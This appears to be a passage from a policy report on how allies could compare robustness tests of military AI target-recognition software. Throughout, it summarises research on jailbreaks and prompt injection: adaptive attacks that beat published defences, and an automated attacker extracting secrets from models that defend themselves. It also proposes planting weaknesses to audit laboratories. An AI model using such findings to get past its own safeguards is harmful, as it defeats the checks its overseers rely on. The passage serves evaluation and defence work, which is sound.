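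There appears to be no published military study in which two countries' laboratories test the same target-recognition model or autonomous vehicle and explain why their results differ. The AUKUS drone trials and the German-American work on autonomous vehicles would be good starting points for one.

### Why the method changes the result

The American software discussed earlier draws boxes around enemy vehicles. Two competent laboratories could test how well it resists deception and get very different figures.

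A robustness result depends heavily on what the attackers in the test knew. A team that has the model can calculate which changes to a picture are most likely to fool it. A team that sees only the boxes the model draws has to experiment, and a team that sees nothing has to guess. A country that expects the enemy to capture one of its drones with the software intact should care most about results from the first kind of team. The attackers' time and skill also matter, as they do in the Common Criteria's scores for attacks.

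Testers can make their assumptions clear by writing down what the attacker may do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, lets the attacker change a pop-up window and the look of pages it controls, but not the user's request, the agent or the defence. A reader who expects a stronger attacker can then tell that the results are too optimistic.

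Settings can change the result even without an attack. If one laboratory has the software draw a box at 50% confidence or higher and another requires 80%, the first will find more vehicles but also raise more false alarms. Scoring rules can also change the result, since one laboratory might count a box that covers half a truck as correct and another might not.

Robustness results also depend on the terrain and the sensors. A disguise that fools an ordinary camera may be useless against an infrared one. Language had a somewhat similar effect in the second joint exercise. In Japan's own tests, attempts to make one of the models break its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

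Finally, two laboratories may not have the same model even when they think they do. The network's guidance warns that the same language model can perform noticeably differently depending on which company hosts it, for example because some companies store the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. An engineer might do the same to fit recognition software into a small drone. A laboratory that tested the full version on a large computer would then have tested a different configuration from the one on the drone.

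### Attackers who adapt

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks may matter most for robustness. Several recent studies measured it for language models using jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences, with methods adjusted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. They were not necessarily dishonest, since their defences did stop the attacks they had tried.

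The drop is not always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. The attacks' average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, so a buyer who relied on the fixed test could have chosen the wrong product.

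Some other defences held up well. The defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) stopped 94% of injected instructions in a fixed test and 87% in an adaptive one. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models protected in nine ways. It eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it. The filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

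An ally cannot correct a result from a fixed test by subtracting a standard amount, because the right correction would be a few points for some defences and nearly the whole score for others. The numbers would differ for target-recognition software, but its developers face the same temptation to build a defence around the attacks they already know.

### Two results for the same software

Suppose two allies test the same version of the recognition software on disguised vehicles. Nation A prepares 400 disguises in advance. Nation B's testers use the software's response to each disguise to improve the next.

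| | Nation A | Nation B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fixed | Adaptive |
| Vehicles recognised | 380 of 400 | 45 of 60 |
| Success rate | 95% | 75% |
| 95% confidence interval | 92.4% to 96.7% | 63% to 84% |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true success rates that would fit the result. The two intervals do not overlap. The two nations recorded 35 mistakes in 460 trials. If the software were equally reliable in both tests, four or five of them should have fallen in B's 60 trials, but 15 did. The chance of that many or more by luck alone is less than one in 200,000.

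Most likely, then, neither laboratory made an error. Laboratory A measured how well the software copes with disguises devised beforehand, and Laboratory B used disguises made specifically for that software.

Suppose nation A's officials will approve the software if it recognises at least 70% of disguised vehicles, and nation B's officials require 90%. Both want the whole confidence interval to lie above their threshold.

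| Evidence | Nation A requires 70% | Nation B requires 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A's fixed test | Approve | Approve |
| B's adaptive test | Unclear | Reject |

If the officials had only the fixed test, they would all approve the software and might never notice that their standards differ. With the adaptive test, B would reject it because even the top of the interval is below 90%. A could not yet decide because 70% lies inside the interval. If the success rate stayed at 75%, A would need about 325 adaptive trials before the whole interval was above 70%. The two governments could argue for a long time about whose threshold is right, but they should first agree on which test to apply it to.

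B's interval is also less reliable than it looks, because the calculation treats the trials as independent and B's testers learn from one to the next. If they discovered a very effective disguise on the 50th trial, the software might have failed nearly all of the next hundred. B should report how the success rate changed over time, which would show whether its testers were still improving when they stopped.

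### The cost of a stricter standard

A country that tolerates very few failures needs many more trials. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, so a laboratory that runs 299 trials and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To say the same about a rate of 0.1%, it needs about 2,995 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the laboratory needs 473 trials instead of 299 to meet the 1% standard.

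Repeating a test many times is affordable for software that analyzes stored images, but much less so for a drone that has to fly. If a drone made 200 flights under jamming and never strayed off course, the results would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1.5%.

Allies can share the testing if they test the same configuration under the same conditions. If nation A has run 299 trials without a failure, B could reach the stricter standard by running 2,696 more without a failure. B would need A's individual results for this, since a certificate that the software met A's 1% standard would not show how many trials A had run.

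The arithmetic assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the software will encounter in use. This is reasonable for mud, fog and worn-out cameras, but not for conditions an opponent chooses.

Suppose that one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the software miss a truck. If testers try 2,995 patterns at random, there is a 74% chance that they never find it. They could then correctly report that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But an enemy who finds the pattern will paint it on every truck, and the software will then miss nearly all of them. Another thousand random trials would be unlikely to reveal the problem, but someone trying to fool the software might find it in a few days.

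### Weaknesses are easier to share than clean results

If nation B tells nation A that a certain pattern of stripes hides a truck from the software, A can test the claim without trusting B's laboratory by painting the stripes on a truck. A has no comparable way to check a report that B's team spent two months attacking the software and found nothing. The value of that result depends on the team's effort, so A has to ask who they were, what access they had and what they tried.

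This suggests that allies should find it easier to rely on each other's failed test results than on each other's passes. This also holds when they tolerate different risks, because two countries can both confirm that a weakness exists even if only one would accept it.

A reported failure can be wrong, as the puzzle with the misnamed file shows, which is a reason to reproduce failures before acting on them. A real weakness may also be unimportant. The stripes might work only from one angle, or only if they are painted accurately to the millimetre, and an enemy in the field could not meet either condition. After confirming that a weakness exists by reproducing the failure, A's officials still have to judge whether an enemy could use it.

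A more serious objection is that some clean results do hold up, as the software filter did through 15,000 attacks. But an engineer can also read the filter's code, which looked for secrets in each answer, and see what it would catch. Outsiders who can inspect why a defence works have less need to trust the people who attacked it. This is possible less often in target recognition, because nobody can write down every way that a truck might look.

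If American, British and Australian teams attack the same version of a system with different methods and none finds a weakness, their combined results are better evidence of robustness than any one team's. The evidence is much weaker if all three used the same published list of attacks. Allies who want to combine their efforts should therefore tell each other which attacks they have already tried, so that the next team can try others.

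Once A tells the developer about the weakness to stripes, the developer will probably retrain the software, and every earlier result will then describe an old version. The stripes are still a useful test of the new version, but a pass alone should not reassure an ally, because the developer knew about the stripes when retraining it.

### Checking the laboratories

Other fields have ways to check whether a laboratory's results can be trusted. In medicine, an organiser may send the same blood sample to many hospitals, which measure it without knowing the correct value. The organiser then compares their results with that value and with each other. If the sample looks like any other patient's, the staff cannot take special care over it. In a round-robin trial, several laboratories measure the same object, or identical copies of it, to see how much their results vary. NATO's ammunition centres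 do something similar when they compare ranges and fire reference cartridges.

The 2024 maths test was in effect a small round-robin trial, and it worked. Singapore's first score stood out, and the teams found the cause. But such a trial can detect only errors that make the results differ. If all three institutes had extracted the model's answers in the same faulty way, their scores would have been wrong but still agreed.

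Allies also need to test how well each laboratory finds robustness failures. An organiser could prepare five versions of a recognition model, plant a hidden weakness in three of them, and give each allied laboratory ten days to examine them. If a laboratory found all three weaknesses and reported none in the two sound versions, its allies would have a reason to take it seriously when it reported finding no weaknesses in other models. If every laboratory missed the same weakness, the allies would know that their laboratories shared a blind spot.

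Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, and laboratories that expect such an exam will prepare for it. The results also depend on a few talented people, so a good score from two years ago means little if those people have left. Even so, the exercise would show more about a laboratory's ability to break software than a visit with presentations would.

Allies should interpret a wide spread of results according to the type of trial. It suggests that something has gone wrong when laboratories run the same fixed test, but it is normal when they choose their own attacks. In the second case, the worst result for the software is usually the most important. An average would make the software look more robust than it is, because an enemy will probably use the attack that works.

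### What an ally needs in a test report

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI safety institute wrote for publication by the country's industry department, sets out what a report on an AI test should contain. Much of it agrees with the network's guidance, which asks testers to keep full logs as well as summary scores. For a military ally to reuse a robustness result, the report would need at least the following:

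- The exact version of the model, the software and hardware around it, and all the settings, including whether the testers had turned off any safeguards.
- The intended use, along with the terrain, weather and sensors in the test, and any important conditions that the testers left out.
- A record of every trial, with what went in and what came out.
- The scoring rules, and how often people checked automatic scores and disagreed with them.
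- What the attackers knew, how many of them there were, how long they worked and whether they adapted their attacks.
- The attacks that failed, and why the team stopped.
- The number of runs, the confidence intervals, faults in the test equipment, and any trials that the testers excluded.
- Every weakness they found, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.
- Who paid for the test, and any connection between the testers and the developer.

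The records of attacks contain more than most civil reports do. With records of individual trials, an ally can judge the results for itself, as it can with film of a munitions test.

Governments are unlikely to agree soon on a common form for reporting this information. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agreed that report templates are useful but not on how flexible they should be. A military template would also need to cover the whole system, not just the model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on models, and this is also true of a gunner who works from a screen.

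Secrecy is the harder problem, as it is for reports on counter-drone systems. ISED suggests that the public get a general description, while developers and trusted governments could receive the attacks themselves over secure channels. For a weapon, the public description might contain almost nothing, and few governments might be trusted with the attacks.

ISED also advises testers to keep much of their test material private, because developers may otherwise train their models on it. If nation B will not show nation A its list of weaknesses, A could likewise prepare its own secret set of disguised vehicles and ask B to let A's specialists run the software on them. A would then get a result that the developer could not have prepared for, without B having to reveal its secrets.
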